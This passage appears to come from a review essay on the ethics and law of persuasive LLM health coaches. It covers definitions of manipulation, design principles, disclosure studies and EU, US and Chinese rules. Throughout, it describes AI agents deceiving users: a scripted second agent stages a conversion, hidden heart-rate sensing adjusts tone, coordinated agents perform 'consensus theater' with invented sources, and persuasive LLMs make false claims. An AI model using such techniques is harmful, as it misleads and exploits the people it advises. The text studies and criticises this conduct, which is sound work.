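LLM coaches also seem to make limited use of the techniques that help people act. *Behavior Change Content and Implementation of Large Language Model–Driven Conversational Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed agents for people with heart disease, diabetes and related conditions. Most of the content meant to change behaviour was information and simple feedback. This may partly explain the weak results, since a patient who already knows they should exercise probably needs a plan more than another explanation.

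No field trial among these studies compared one agent with several. Silacci and colleagues gave each student a single partner, and the home study of the Council of Coaches had no group with only one coach. A system called "multi-agent" may also present only one agent to the user. *Personalised health plan development using agentic AI* (2026) describes a system in Singapore in which several LLM agents prepare a health plan, but the user deals with one digital assistant. The pilot study measured satisfaction among 20 residents and 7 clinicians and did not test whether health habits changed.

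Several virtual coaches might hold users' interest longer than one because they have more to talk about, or lose it sooner because users never get to know any of them well. Either effect would take weeks to appear, but researchers have compared one agent with several only in single sessions, which are too short to detect it.

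## When persuasion becomes deception or manipulation

A virtual coach that gets someone to walk every day for years may still have done so by deceiving them. Fogg's later definition of persuasion rules out deception but doesn't specify which techniques count as deceptive. Manipulation is harder to define. Philosophers usually distinguish it from both coercion and rational persuasion and describe it as influence that evades or exploits people's judgement instead of engaging it, but they agree on little else.

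Four techniques from the experiments on persuasive agents make good test cases:

- Small talk: a coach asks how the user is and responds warmly before recommending exercise.
- Animal victim: a whale asks the user to buy less packaging and speaks as a victim of plastic waste.
- Staged conversion: a second agent doubts the advice and then accepts it, following a script that the user knows nothing about.
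- Hidden sensing: an agent reads the user's heart rate and pupils and adjusts its tone without telling them.

### Definitions of manipulation

Some philosophers say that manipulation bypasses reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that very few kinds of influence would qualify if this is taken literally. Subliminal advertising would, if it worked as people imagine, but none of the four techniques would, because the user still hears the advice and decides what to do.

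A looser version counts any non-rational influence as manipulation. It covers small talk, the whale and hidden sensing whenever feeling partly takes the place of evidence, but it also covers graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking and dressing up for a job interview. The staged conversion is an awkward case for both versions because the user may reason sensibly from fake evidence, inferring that arguments that changed a sceptic's mind are probably good.

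The philosopher Joel Rudinow (1978) defined manipulation as influencing someone by deceiving them or by playing on a supposed weakness. The staged conversion is manipulative because it deceives. Small talk with a cheerful commuter probably isn't manipulative, but the same small talk with an isolated widower might be if the designer is counting on his loneliness. Whether hidden sensing is manipulative depends on how the agent uses the signals. An agent that presses harder when a racing heart suggests stress is exploiting a weakness, but one that slows down to explain is not. Deciding what counts as a weakness is difficult. Compassion for a suffering whale usually doesn't count as one, even though a designer can exploit it.

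In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018) define manipulation as hidden influence. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), they add that online manipulators target and exploit weaknesses in how people make decisions. By hidden, they mean that people aren't aware of the influence and couldn't easily become aware of it. Hidden sensing and the staged conversion clearly meet this condition, unlike the whale's appeal. Small talk falls in between, because users hear it but may not realise that it is meant to make the advice more persuasive.

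The main objection to defining manipulation as hidden influence is that people also manipulate each other openly, by nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure. A panel of agents that all press the user to agree may be manipulative even though it hides nothing. Some philosophers reply that only the intention needs to be hidden, but a teenager nagging for a new phone doesn't hide that either.

Robert Noggle (1996) treats manipulation as a kind of trickery in which the manipulator tries to give someone a false belief, an emotion that doesn't suit the situation, or some other faulty state of mind. Sympathy for the whale is appropriate if sea animals suffer as it describes, but not if the script exaggerates their suffering. Hidden sensing need not involve trickery, since an agent can deliver a true argument in a calm voice.

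| Definition | Small talk | Animal victim | Staged conversion | Hidden sensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason entirely | No | No | No | No |
| Any non-rational influence | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Deception or exploiting weakness | If it misleads or exploits loneliness | If it exaggerates | Yes | If it exploits stress |
| Hidden influence | If its purpose is hidden | No | Yes | Yes |
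| Trickery | If users believe the coach cares | If it exaggerates | Yes | Not necessarily |

The staged conversion is the clearest case of manipulation. Whether the other techniques are manipulative depends on details the designer controls, such as what the script claims and how the agent uses a user's heartbeat. The philosopher Anne Barnhill suggests that in practical ethics, agreeing on a definition often matters less than finding the feature people object to and asking whether it is really a problem. There are three arguments of this kind, about falsehood, evasion of judgement and lack of consent.

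### Care and expertise that the agent lacks

The deception argument runs as follows:

1. The agent shows care or expertise that it lacks.
2. This display does part of the persuading.
3. The user's agreement therefore rests partly on a falsehood.
4. It is wrong to win agreement in this way.

One objection is that a display isn't a lie when everybody knows it is a performance. Users know that the agent is artificial, just as they know that a film is fiction, and nobody accuses an actor who plays a doctor of deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives drama as an example of a setting where playing on people's emotions doesn't seem wrong.

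The usual reply is that people can respond socially despite this knowledge, as they did in the early experiments with desktop computers. Some users also lack it, like those who took "Jessie (bot)" for a human.

But a feeling can persist without a false belief, as when someone cries at a film knowing that nobody has died. If users really do understand what the agent is, the complaint must be that it used feelings they would discount on reflection, not that it deceived them about what it is. That complaint is closer to the autonomy argument.

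The comparison with fiction has limits too. People go to a film to be moved, and they aren't then advised on medical treatment. Patricia Greenspan argues that manipulation, when it is wrong, violates the terms of a particular relationship. Patients expect a health adviser's credentials to be real, but audiences don't expect this of an actor. Users also learn little about an agent's expertise from knowing that it is artificial. An LLM that mentions its "twenty years on the ward" is making a false claim, even if its advice about heart disease is excellent.

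The claim that these displays persuade people can also be challenged. The exercise agent Elizabeth was less persuasive after small talk, and people may rate an agent as highly credible because it has already persuaded them. But some false cues do affect what people believe. Hien Nguyen and Judith Masthoff, writing in the proceedings of AISB (2008), a British convention on artificial intelligence, asked 59 people to judge a web page about the health benefits of exercise. The page's average credibility rating was 4.62 with a photograph of a credible-looking person, 4.30 with no photograph, and 3.90 with a photograph of a less credible-looking person. The photographs came from a clip-art library, so the people in them had nothing to do with the page.

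A second page, about planning a fitness programme, showed no significant difference. The experiment did not test whether attitudes to exercise changed. Researchers therefore have to test the argument one cue at a time. If a cue has no effect, the designer may have tried to mislead people but hasn't won their agreement through a falsehood.

Even when a false cue has some effect, the user may also have good reasons to agree. If walking will lower their blood pressure, it may not matter much that the coach's warmth was an act. A fair test is whether the user would still agree after learning the truth. Someone who keeps walking after finding out that the second agent followed a script has lost little, but someone who stops was relying on the deception. Researchers could measure this by revealing the script to half the participants and comparing the two groups.

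### Influence that helps people by evading their judgement

The autonomy argument doesn't require a falsehood:

1. Some techniques change what people do by evading their judgement.
2. Such influence undermines people's autonomy, meaning their ability to govern their own choices.
3. Undermining someone's autonomy wrongs them even if they benefit.

A common objection is that all speech has some non-rational influence on the listener. A surgeon has to give an operation's results as a survival rate or a death rate, or at least put one first, and patients tend to prefer an operation described as having a 90 per cent survival rate to one described as having a 10 per cent death rate. A virtual coach has to use some tone of voice, so it might as well use one that helps.

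The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares unavoidable influence to passengers bumping into each other on a crowded underground train. The bumping doesn't entitle a passenger to shove a rival for a job out of the door, and likewise the fact that some influence is unavoidable doesn't excuse every deliberate use of it. But a deliberate choice of tone isn't necessarily like a shove, since speaking calmly may help a user to follow the argument and judge it for themselves.

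Whether manipulation undermines autonomy is also debatable. Sarah Buss argues that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that an autonomous person might welcome some manipulation, for instance in courtship. *Autonomy and online manipulation* also argues that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous. On this view, critics who say that a technology reduces autonomy need empirical evidence that it does, not just proof that it manipulates people.

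Defenders of the argument reply that false information makes people less able to achieve their chosen goals. Massimo Renzo adds that a manipulator exploits people's ability to reason and makes it serve the manipulator's ends. Both replies fit the staged conversion well, but they fit hidden sensing less well if everything the agent says is true and relevant. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right. This view may explain hidden sensing better, and the obvious candidate is the right to keep one's heartbeat private.

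The argument is hardest to defend when manipulation helps people do what they had already decided to do. Suppose a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. The friend seems to have supported her autonomy. Similarly, a coach might invent a story about another quitter to stop an ex-smoker from buying cigarettes.

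The reply is that helping honestly would still have been better. Philosophers call manipulation of this kind *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it always counts against an action but other considerations can outweigh it. This seems the most reasonable view for health agents. A designer who uses it as a defence has to show that the benefit is large and that no honest method would have worked nearly as well. The second point would be difficult to show for conspiracy theories, because an AI that only supplied facts also reduced people's belief in them.

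### Whether choosing a goal licenses the method

Designers can answer both arguments by appealing to consent:

1. The user chose the goal.
2. People who choose a goal accept the means of reaching it.
3. The agent therefore doesn't wrong them by using whatever works.

Users often don't fully choose the goals a virtual agent promotes. Someone who signs up to "get fit" hasn't agreed to a target of 10,000 steps a day, and a shopper who meets a virtual talking whale may never have asked for help with packaging. A virtual coach can partly solve this by asking users what they want and checking again every few weeks, but that doesn't help when a company or charity sets the goal.

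Choosing a goal doesn't mean consenting to every method of reaching it, just as wanting relief from back pain doesn't mean consenting to any operation a surgeon recommends. Jacobs (2019), in *Two ethical concerns about the use of persuasive technology for vulnerable people*, therefore considers only persuasion where users would reasonably consent to both the ends and the means. In Jacobs's definition, persuasion may appeal to emotion or authority as well as reason, but users must know that the influence is intentional and how it works. The persuasion must also leave their options open and serve their own interests and goals.

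A designer might reply that some methods stop working once users know about them, and that people can sensibly choose not to know. A smoker may tell a friend, "Do whatever it takes, and don't tell me how." This is real consent to secrecy, but most people who download a walking app have not given it.

Designers can also describe a method in advance without announcing each use of it. During setup, a virtual coach could say that it may read the user's heart rate and change its tone in response. A user who accepts this won't notice every adjustment, but knows they happen and can turn the sensing off. Designers can't rely on consent that a charming agent talked people into giving, because medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation makes consent invalid.

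What users "would reasonably" accept is a weaker standard than what they have accepted, because the designer has to guess and has a commercial interest in guessing that they would say yes. Agreeing to a goal therefore doesn't mean agreeing to undisclosed methods, unless the user has also agreed that the methods can stay undisclosed, within limits the user understands.

### Early principles for designers

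In 1999, Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander published one of the first sets of ethical principles for persuasive technology. They judged persuasion by its motives, methods and outcomes, and proposed eight rules:

1. Never aim at an outcome that would be unethical if it came about without the technology.
2. Never act from a motive that would be unethical in ordinary persuasion.
3. Take responsibility for all reasonably predictable outcomes.
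4. Respect users' privacy at least as much as your own.
5. Examine closely any technology that passes personal information to a third party.
6. Disclose your motives, methods and intended outcomes, unless this would significantly undermine an otherwise ethical goal.
7. Do not misinform people in order to persuade them.
8. Never try to persuade people of something that you would not consent to be persuaded of yourself.

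Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander suggest treating the rules as risk factors, so a design is more suspect the more rules it breaks. Their example of misinformation is a bathroom scale that shows a teenage girl a weight below her real one, to reduce her risk of an eating disorder. The motive and intended outcome are good, but the method is not, and she may stop trusting persuasive technology altogether if she finds out. They also think people are worse at detecting lies from computers than from humans, because people don't expect computers to lie and can't look for signs such as sweating or a shaking voice.

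The staged conversion breaks the rule against misinforming people. Hidden sensing is harder to judge because the disclosure rule has an exception. The designer of a sensing coach could argue that health is an ethical goal and that users would respond less if they knew about the sensing. This exception is the weakest point in the scheme because it lets designers judge their own case and is most useful to those whose methods depend most on concealment.

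### Persuasion as a conversation

The philosopher Andreas Spahn (2011) offers a more demanding standard in *Moralische Maschinen?*, starting from the discourse ethics of Jürgen Habermas. Habermas held that anyone who speaks in good faith implicitly claims that their message is understandable, true, sincerely meant and appropriate in the situation. Persuasive technology also sends messages, even if only through a flashing seat-belt light, so Spahn argues that its makers should meet the same four claims.

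Spahn applies this to an on-screen character that responds to a household's energy use with "Super! Keep it up!" A household can check a figure in kilowatt-hours, but not whether its consumption really is "super" or who decided what counts as super. Spahn doesn't think machines have intentions, so the claim of sincerity applies to the designer or the company, and users must be able to trust that the persuasion is in their interest. Appropriateness is the hardest claim to assess, because it raises the question of whether to persuade people at all, rather than leave them alone or pass a law.

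A virtual coach's small talk can be partly defended as sincere if the sincerity is attributed to its designers. The coach feels nothing, but it can express the real concern of the people who built it. However, they care about users' health in general, while the coach appears to be interested in how one particular user slept last night.

Spahn also objects that persuasive technology usually works in only one direction. When two people argue, either may persuade the other, but a driver cannot persuade a seat-belt light. In *Trust, Discourse Ethics, and Persuasive Technology*, Nickel and Spahn want systems that adapt to their users' values, partly because users could then test whether a system deserves their trust. Spahn suggests letting users decide how often a program reminds them and how persistent it is, and switch the persuasion off.

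*Are persuasive technologies really able to communicate?* objects that discourse ethics suits only a few persuasive strategies, because most persuasive technology offers no reasons or arguments. This is a good objection for a warning light but a weaker one for an LLM agent, which gives reasons and answers objections. However, if an LLM's instructions fix its conclusion, it can respond thoughtfully to everything the user says and still never change its recommendation, so the conversation only looks two-way. A simple test of a virtual exercise coach is whether a user can get it to change the plan by explaining why they would rather swim than walk.

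### The cost of refusing to persuade

Avoiding persuasion altogether also carries risks. Jacobs notes that smoking, overeating and inactivity contribute significantly to serious chronic diseases. The philosopher Marcia Baron treats manipulativeness as a vice of trying too hard to influence others, and holds that trying too little is also a vice, as when people withhold helpful advice or let a drunk guest drive home. If a health service refused to use an agent that could get patients to take their medicine, some patients would stay ill.

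This argument supports persuasion more than it supports manipulation. Suppose that 5 out of 100 smokers quit without help, 10 quit with an honest coach and 12 quit with a manipulative one. The honest coach already helps five more people quit, so manipulation adds only two. Those two people's health still matters, and somebody who thinks that benefits can outweigh manipulation might choose the manipulative coach. But the evidence that virtual coaches change behaviour for long is weak, and there is even less evidence that manipulative ones do better.

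Brown (2024) writes in *'Sneaky' Persuasion in Public Health Risk Communication* that ethicists who write about public health largely endorse persuasion. Brown objects that much of this persuasion is "sneaky" because it looks like neutral information but gives a distorted picture of the evidence. An agent could do this without making a false statement, by mentioning every benefit of a treatment and none of the drawbacks.

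A virtual coach can try to influence people honestly, without manipulating them. *Paternalistic persuasion* describes a scale of approaches for doctors, from informing patients of the pros and cons, through recommending an option and giving reasons, to persuading them. A virtual coach could start by informing users, then say which option it recommends and why. It could also appeal to their feelings, if they can see what it is doing.

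### Vulnerable users, dependence and stereotypes

A technique that is harmless for most users may harm a few. Jacobs imagines Miriam, an 88-year-old who lives alone and uses a pill bottle that flashes when she should take her medicine. The bottle also records whether she took it, and the company can share the record with her family and carers if she agrees. Because she depends on them, she may find it hard to refuse. They could then use the record to decide that she should move to a nursing home, even if she doesn't want to.

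Jacobs's other example is Elisa, a woman in her early twenties who exercises excessively because of an eating disorder. She uses a calorie-counting app that awards badges and lets her compare herself with others. Jacobs cites research in which people with eating disorders widely used the app and felt it contributed to their symptoms, although their impression doesn't prove that it did. Jacobs calls it "pathogenic vulnerability" when an attempt to help makes people more vulnerable.

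Miriam and Elisa could both be said to have consented, but Miriam may have agreed only because she needs her carers, and Elisa's goal is part of her illness. A coach that praises every extra step could harm someone like Elisa while helping her meet the goal she set. Designers who rely on consent also need to ask how easily users can refuse, and when the coach should stop helping them towards a goal.

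Users may also come to depend on an agent. Spahn asks whether people who get used to technical nudges will think for themselves less and less, but also suggests that reminders could make moral choices more visible in daily life. Researchers could test for dependence by switching the agent off and seeing how well people manage without it. Dependence is most troubling when the designer encourages it, for example by making users doubt their own judgement so that they rely on the agent's. A company that earns money from continued use has a reason to encourage dependence even if, as in the *Bloom* trial, the extra time in the app brings users no clear benefit.

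Choosing an agent's appearance for its persuasive effect can reinforce stereotypes. Nguyen and Masthoff had participants judge the age, gender, profession and credibility of people in photographs, to choose suitable ones for later experiments. This is good experimental practice, but a company that did the same for a hospital's virtual doctor might find that users trust an older man most. If every hospital then chose an older man, users would have even more reason to expect doctors to look like that. In the telephone experiment with male and female voices, the female voice lost some of its influence when it argued against gender stereotypes, so a designer interested only in persuasion would use women's voices only for topics that people already associate with women.

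Designers can match an agent to its users without relying on stereotypes. Gabby's designers made her an African American woman to reach Black women, not because users might think that only an African American woman could know about health. A clumsy script could still turn a character like her into a caricature.

### Who sets the goal and who is responsible

*Persuasive Technology and computational manipulation* cites a definition of persuasive technology that, unlike Fogg's, explicitly covers systems that work against their users' interests. For example, a virtual coach might belong to a shop that wants to sell running shoes. Nickel and Spahn propose a "sincerity requirement", under which the technology must promote a value that the user shares or would in principle agree with. The shop's coach could meet this requirement when it recommends running, but not when it recommends shoes the user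 doesn't need.

A bad goal or method does more harm when it reaches more people. Susser and colleagues argue that information technology makes manipulation much easier and its effects potentially more debilitating. Jacobs points out that a computer never gets tired or discouraged, and can enter places such as a bedroom where a human persuader would not be welcome. Suppose a misleading line seriously harms one listener in a thousand. A human coach with 50 clients would probably never see a case, but a virtual coach with a million users would harm about a thousand. If an LLM words its advice differently for each of them, they will find it harder to discover that it misled them all in the same way.

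Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander hold the people who make and buy persuasive technology responsible for its effects, not the technology itself. If a slot machine entices someone to gamble away their savings, its makers and owners share the responsibility with the gambler. The makers and owners are responsible only for what they could reasonably have predicted. Similarly, someone who persuades a stranger to eat a kumquat isn't to blame if the stranger dies of a very rare allergy, but would be if the allergy were common. A user who was deceived should bear less responsibility than the gambler, because they didn't know what they were choosing.

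LLMs complicate the question of intent because nobody writes or approves each sentence. A program can also test many messages and keep those that sell the most, which can produce a manipulative technique that no person intended. If manipulation requires an intention to mislead, then nobody would have manipulated the customers in such a case.

In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk avoids this result by defining manipulation as negligent influence. On this account, people manipulate others when they choose a method of influence without caring whether it reveals reasons to them. A politician who gives voters good arguments for protecting the environment but cares only about winning therefore counts as a manipulator, though many people would call the politician insincere but not manipulative.

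Klenk's definition works better for automated persuasion. *Levers* used a program that selected replies by their predicted effect, whether or not they gave people a good reason. A company that deployed such a program without checking how it persuaded people would be negligent in Klenk's sense. The company could not use the excuse that nobody had written the false sentences, because experiments had already shown that persuasive LLMs make many false claims.

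## Disclosure, consent and legal limits

Many objections to persuasive agents concern what users don't know, so an obvious remedy is to tell them. A virtual walking coach, for example, could tell its users four things.

| What the user learns | What the coach might say | Concern it deals with | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the agent is artificial | "I'm an AI coach." | Mistaking the coach for a person who cares | Whether the advice is sound |
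| That it aims to persuade | "I'm here to get you walking more." | Taking one-sided advice for neutral information | Who benefits |
| Whose aim it serves | "Your health insurer pays for me." | Conflicts of interest | How the coach persuades |
| Which data and methods it uses | "I read your heart rate and adjust my tone." | Hidden influence | Whether the user can refuse |

An AI label is the easiest disclosure to provide and often has the least effect. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, labelling the chatbot as AI made no difference to how much it persuaded people, while showing them its aim and instructions roughly halved its persuasive effect.

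Even all four disclosures together don't amount to consent. A user who learns that an insurer's coach reads their pulse has consented only if they can refuse without losing the coach or paying more for insurance. Disclosure also doesn't make false claims acceptable. A coach that openly works for a shoe shop still deceives people if it falsely claims that the shoes prevent knee injuries.

### Training people by having them play an LLM

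Another approach is to prepare users before they meet a persuasive agent. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tested a 15-minute game called LLMimic, in which the player acts as an LLM in training. Players first predict the next word in a text, then imitate model answers, and finally choose whichever of two acceptable replies would earn the higher reward. They also produce messages urging someone to lose weight, and see how LLMs use emotional appeals and personal details to persuade.

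The researchers analysed data from 274 adults in the United States. About half played the game, and the rest watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Each person then met one of three LLM agents. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, one tried to get money by any means and for no particular cause, and one helped book a hotel while promoting certain hotels as "Featured". Participants knew no real money would change hands, but the researchers asked them to act as if it would.

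People who had played the game had 42 per cent lower odds of doing what the agent wanted (odds ratio 0.58, 95 per cent interval 0.35 to 0.96). The corresponding drop in the share of people who agreed is smaller. In the video group, 32.4 per cent agreed to pay the agent that had no cause, and 42 per cent lower odds would reduce that to about 22 per cent, or a third fewer people. The upper end of the interval is close to 1, which would mean no effect.

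Compliance fell in all three scenarios, including the charity appeal. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the game seems to build general resistance, which might also make people less responsive to an agent that encourages exercise. But they also see some signs of discernment. Among people who agreed to pay, those who had played the game gave more to the charity than those who had watched the video ($71.81 versus $62.54) and less to the agent with no cause ($43.18 versus $60.82).

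These averages are weak evidence because they leave out everyone who refused. If the game led less enthusiastic donors to refuse, the average gift would rise even if nobody gave more. The groups were also small, with about 45 people in each of the six combinations of training and scenario, not all of whom paid.

The hotel results are even harder to interpret as discernment. People who had played the game rated the booking agent as more truthful than the video group did (6.17 against 5.31). But when the researchers had an LLM classify the agent's techniques, the most common were "information bias" and appeals to scarcity. If the classification is right, the players may have overestimated how truthful the agent was.

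Training improves discernment only if it reduces bad persuasion more than good. It would do so if, for example, it cut the share of people who pay a fraudster from 30 to 15 per cent, but the share who follow an honest coach only from 60 to 58 per cent. If the second figure fell to 40 per cent instead, the training would mostly have made people harder to persuade in general. That resistance may still be worth having for frequent targets of fraud, but it could harm a patient who needs encouragement to take their tablets.

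It is also unclear why the game worked. Players scored higher on a questionnaire about AI literacy, but people's scores did not predict whether they resisted the agents. Trust in AI fell by a similar amount in both groups. The lessons on persuasion may have mattered more than the role-play, and a version of the game without them would help test this. Participants met the agent in the same session as the training, so the study can't show how long the protection lasts.

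### Warnings and notices

A just-in-time warning appears during the conversation when a second program detects a manipulative message. It might read, "This message creates false urgency." Such a warning could teach discernment better than a general lesson because it is about a particular message and leaves the user free to accept the rest.

Warnings about manipulative messages can only help users if the detector is accurate. Fan and colleagues cite research in which overt persuasion by AI was relatively easy to identify but subtle cues were not. False alarms are another problem when manipulation is rare. Suppose 5 of a virtual coach's 100 messages are manipulative, and a detector catches 4 of them but also flags 10 per cent of the honest ones. The user sees about 14 warnings, of which 9 or 10 are wrong. A user who believes them all will distrust more than twice as many honest messages as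 manipulative ones, while one who notices the errors may start ignoring every warning.

A good test would show some users the same warnings on honest messages. If the warnings reduced persuasion equally for honest and dishonest messages, they would only be making people suspicious.

A notice of persuasive intent comes before the conversation and applies to all of it. The clearest example is the instructions that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed participants. Those instructions also included an order to conceal the aim, so people might resist an honest persuader less. Vaguer notices may do little. Fan and colleagues cite research in which messages still influenced people who had been told the messages might be biased.

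### Showing whether agents are independent

When several agents agree, users also need to know whether the agents reached their views independently. Lee and Lee warn of "consensus theater", in which coordinated agents stage agreement to steer the user. They also describe how one agent could introduce a false but plausible source, which the others then cite until it looks well supported.

Lee and Lee suggest that the interface show which tools, memory and sources the agents share, and point out when agents are reusing the same evidence. It could also keep a short record of why an agent changed its position. If an agent was scripted to change its mind, an accurate record would read, "Changed its view in the third turn because its instructions said so." The software that runs the agents should write this record, because an LLM told to play a sceptic could invent a reason.

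They also propose slowing the user down. If the agents agree quickly, the interface could ask the user for their own reasons, or hide the agents' agreement until the user has had time to think. This takes effort, so it suits a decision about medication better than the choice of a film.

### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act deals with persuasive agents in two ways. Article 5 has banned certain kinds of manipulation since February 2025, and Article 50 has required disclosure since 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It added bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss' memo *Next stop on the digital omnibus*, the amendment did not delay the disclosure duties.

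The ban on manipulation applies only when four conditions hold together:

1. Somebody sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques are meant to distort a person's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The person therefore decides something they otherwise would not have.
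4. The decision causes significant harm to somebody, or is reasonably likely to.

Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban applies even if nobody intended the manipulation. According to the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, it also covers manipulative techniques that a system has learned from its training data or from feedback. This partly solves the problem that nobody writes or approves each sentence an LLM produces. The Commission is lenient about incidental false statements if the provider has warned users and added safeguards, but less so in sensitive areas such as health.

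The Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion, which may appeal to emotions as well as reason but must be open about the system's objectives and give accurate information. In its view, a language app that uses subliminal techniques is not manipulative if it is open about them and users freely consent.

Article 50 requires providers to design an AI system so that people know they are interacting with one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, explain what this involves:

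- The notice must come no later than the first interaction. A line in the terms and conditions isn't enough, and neither is calling the agent an "assistant".
- Agents that act on somebody's behalf must also disclose who that is.
- Periodic reminders are likely to be necessary in riskier settings, such as health advice or conversations with older people.
- Providers can leave out the notice only if there is "almost no doubt" that the agent is artificial. Realistic figures in virtual reality don't meet this test.

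The disclosure duty has gaps. The Commission excludes simple rule-based replies from the definition of an AI system, so some older virtual coaches with fully written scripts may fall outside it. Systems used only for scientific research are exempt, which allows experiments that hide whether an agent is artificial. Article 50 requires disclosure that an agent is artificial, but it contains no general duty to disclose that the agent is trying to persuade.

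### Rules in the United States and China

The United States has no single equivalent, and state laws differ in what they cover. California's bot law, in force since 2019, prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote, so it does not cover a bot that only tries to get people to exercise.

Newer laws deal with companion chatbots, which maintain something like a relationship with the user. New York's law, which has applied since November 2025, requires a notice that the user is not talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. California's, which has applied since January 2026, requires a notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, and regular reminders for users known to be minors. Both also require a procedure for responding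 to users who express suicidal thoughts.

China's approach is closer to a ban on manipulation. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, published draft measures on services that imitate human personality and interact with users emotionally. The draft required providers to tell users they were dealing with AI and remind them to pause after two hours of continuous use. It also prohibited using algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or "emotional traps" to get users to make unreasonable decisions.

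### A health coach with two agents

Suppose a company in the EU sells subscriptions to an LLM-based health coach called Nora, which recommends a daily walk. A second agent, Sam, says he is also trying to get fit. Sam expresses doubt about Nora's advice for two turns and then, as instructed, says it has convinced him.

Article 50 requires the company to make clear that both agents are artificial. A notice about Nora alone would not be enough, because users might take Sam for another customer. The company can't argue that the agents are obviously artificial, since its customers include older people. It will probably have to repeat the notice because Nora gives health advice. Consumer law may also require it to state before the sale that the coaching comes from an AI. The company does not have to disclose in any of these notices that Sam's change of mind was scripted.

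The ban on manipulation probably doesn't apply either. Sam's conversion looks like a deceptive technique, but it is less clear that it appreciably impairs users' decisions. In Sasaki and Inaba's experiment, adding a companion that changed its mind did not reliably make the persuader more effective. A daily walk also does most people no significant harm. The Commission says the ban does not cover even a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the benefits outweigh it.

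But if Nora urged users to exercise hard without rest or water, and Sam's agreement led some of them to do it, the company could break the ban even if it intended no harm. The Commission gives almost the same example, which ends in a heart attack. If the two agents targeted older people with expensive and unnecessary treatments, a separate ban on exploiting age, disability or poverty could apply.

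If Nora also inferred users' emotions from their heart rate, whoever deployed the coach would have to tell them. Emotion recognition also counts as high-risk under the Act, which brings further duties such as risk management and human oversight. According to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a note by the law firm Orrick, the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

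EU consumer law may be a better remedy for a harmless but deceptive script, because it prohibits misleading commercial practices without requiring significant harm. The company could be liable, even though nobody was hurt, if Sam's conversion helped to sell the subscription or a more expensive plan. The case would be much weaker if the conversion only got paying customers to walk more.

Nora might count as a companion in New York if she remembered earlier conversations and asked users unprompted how they felt. The company would need a notice in California if users could reasonably mistake Sam for a person. Neither law would require the company to reveal the script. The Chinese draft's clause on misleading information is more relevant, but to apply it, a regulator would have to explain why deciding to take a daily walk was unreasonable.

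### What the rules leave undefined

The AI Act does not define "significant harm". The Commission suggests considering how severe, widespread and long-lasting the harm is, whether it can be reversed and how vulnerable the people affected are. A bruise would usually be too minor, while a serious effect on health would qualify. But the Commission says the effect on individuals must be significant in each case, so many small harms may not count as significant harm together. If a virtual coach persuaded a million people to spend €5 each on a useless supplement, the ban might not apply, even though they would lose €5 million in total.

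The Act does not define "purposefully manipulative" or "deceptive" techniques either. The Commission describes manipulative techniques as undermining people's autonomy, but philosophers disagree about what autonomy requires.

"Appreciably impairing" a decision is just as hard to measure. Most persuasion experiments record how far people changed their minds, but good evidence and invented statistics can produce the same change. To detect impairment, researchers would also have to test whether people understood their options and whether they would decide differently once they knew how the agent had influenced them.

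Companies can't rely on simulated users to answer these questions. OpenAI designed the test in which an agent tries to get money for no particular cause, and reported that the agent succeeded up to 57 per cent of the time against another AI, GPT-4o. When people in the video group faced the same kind of agent, the figure was 32.4 per cent, which suggests that the simulation overstated how easily people give in. Simulations could just as well understate this for other techniques or more vulnerable users.
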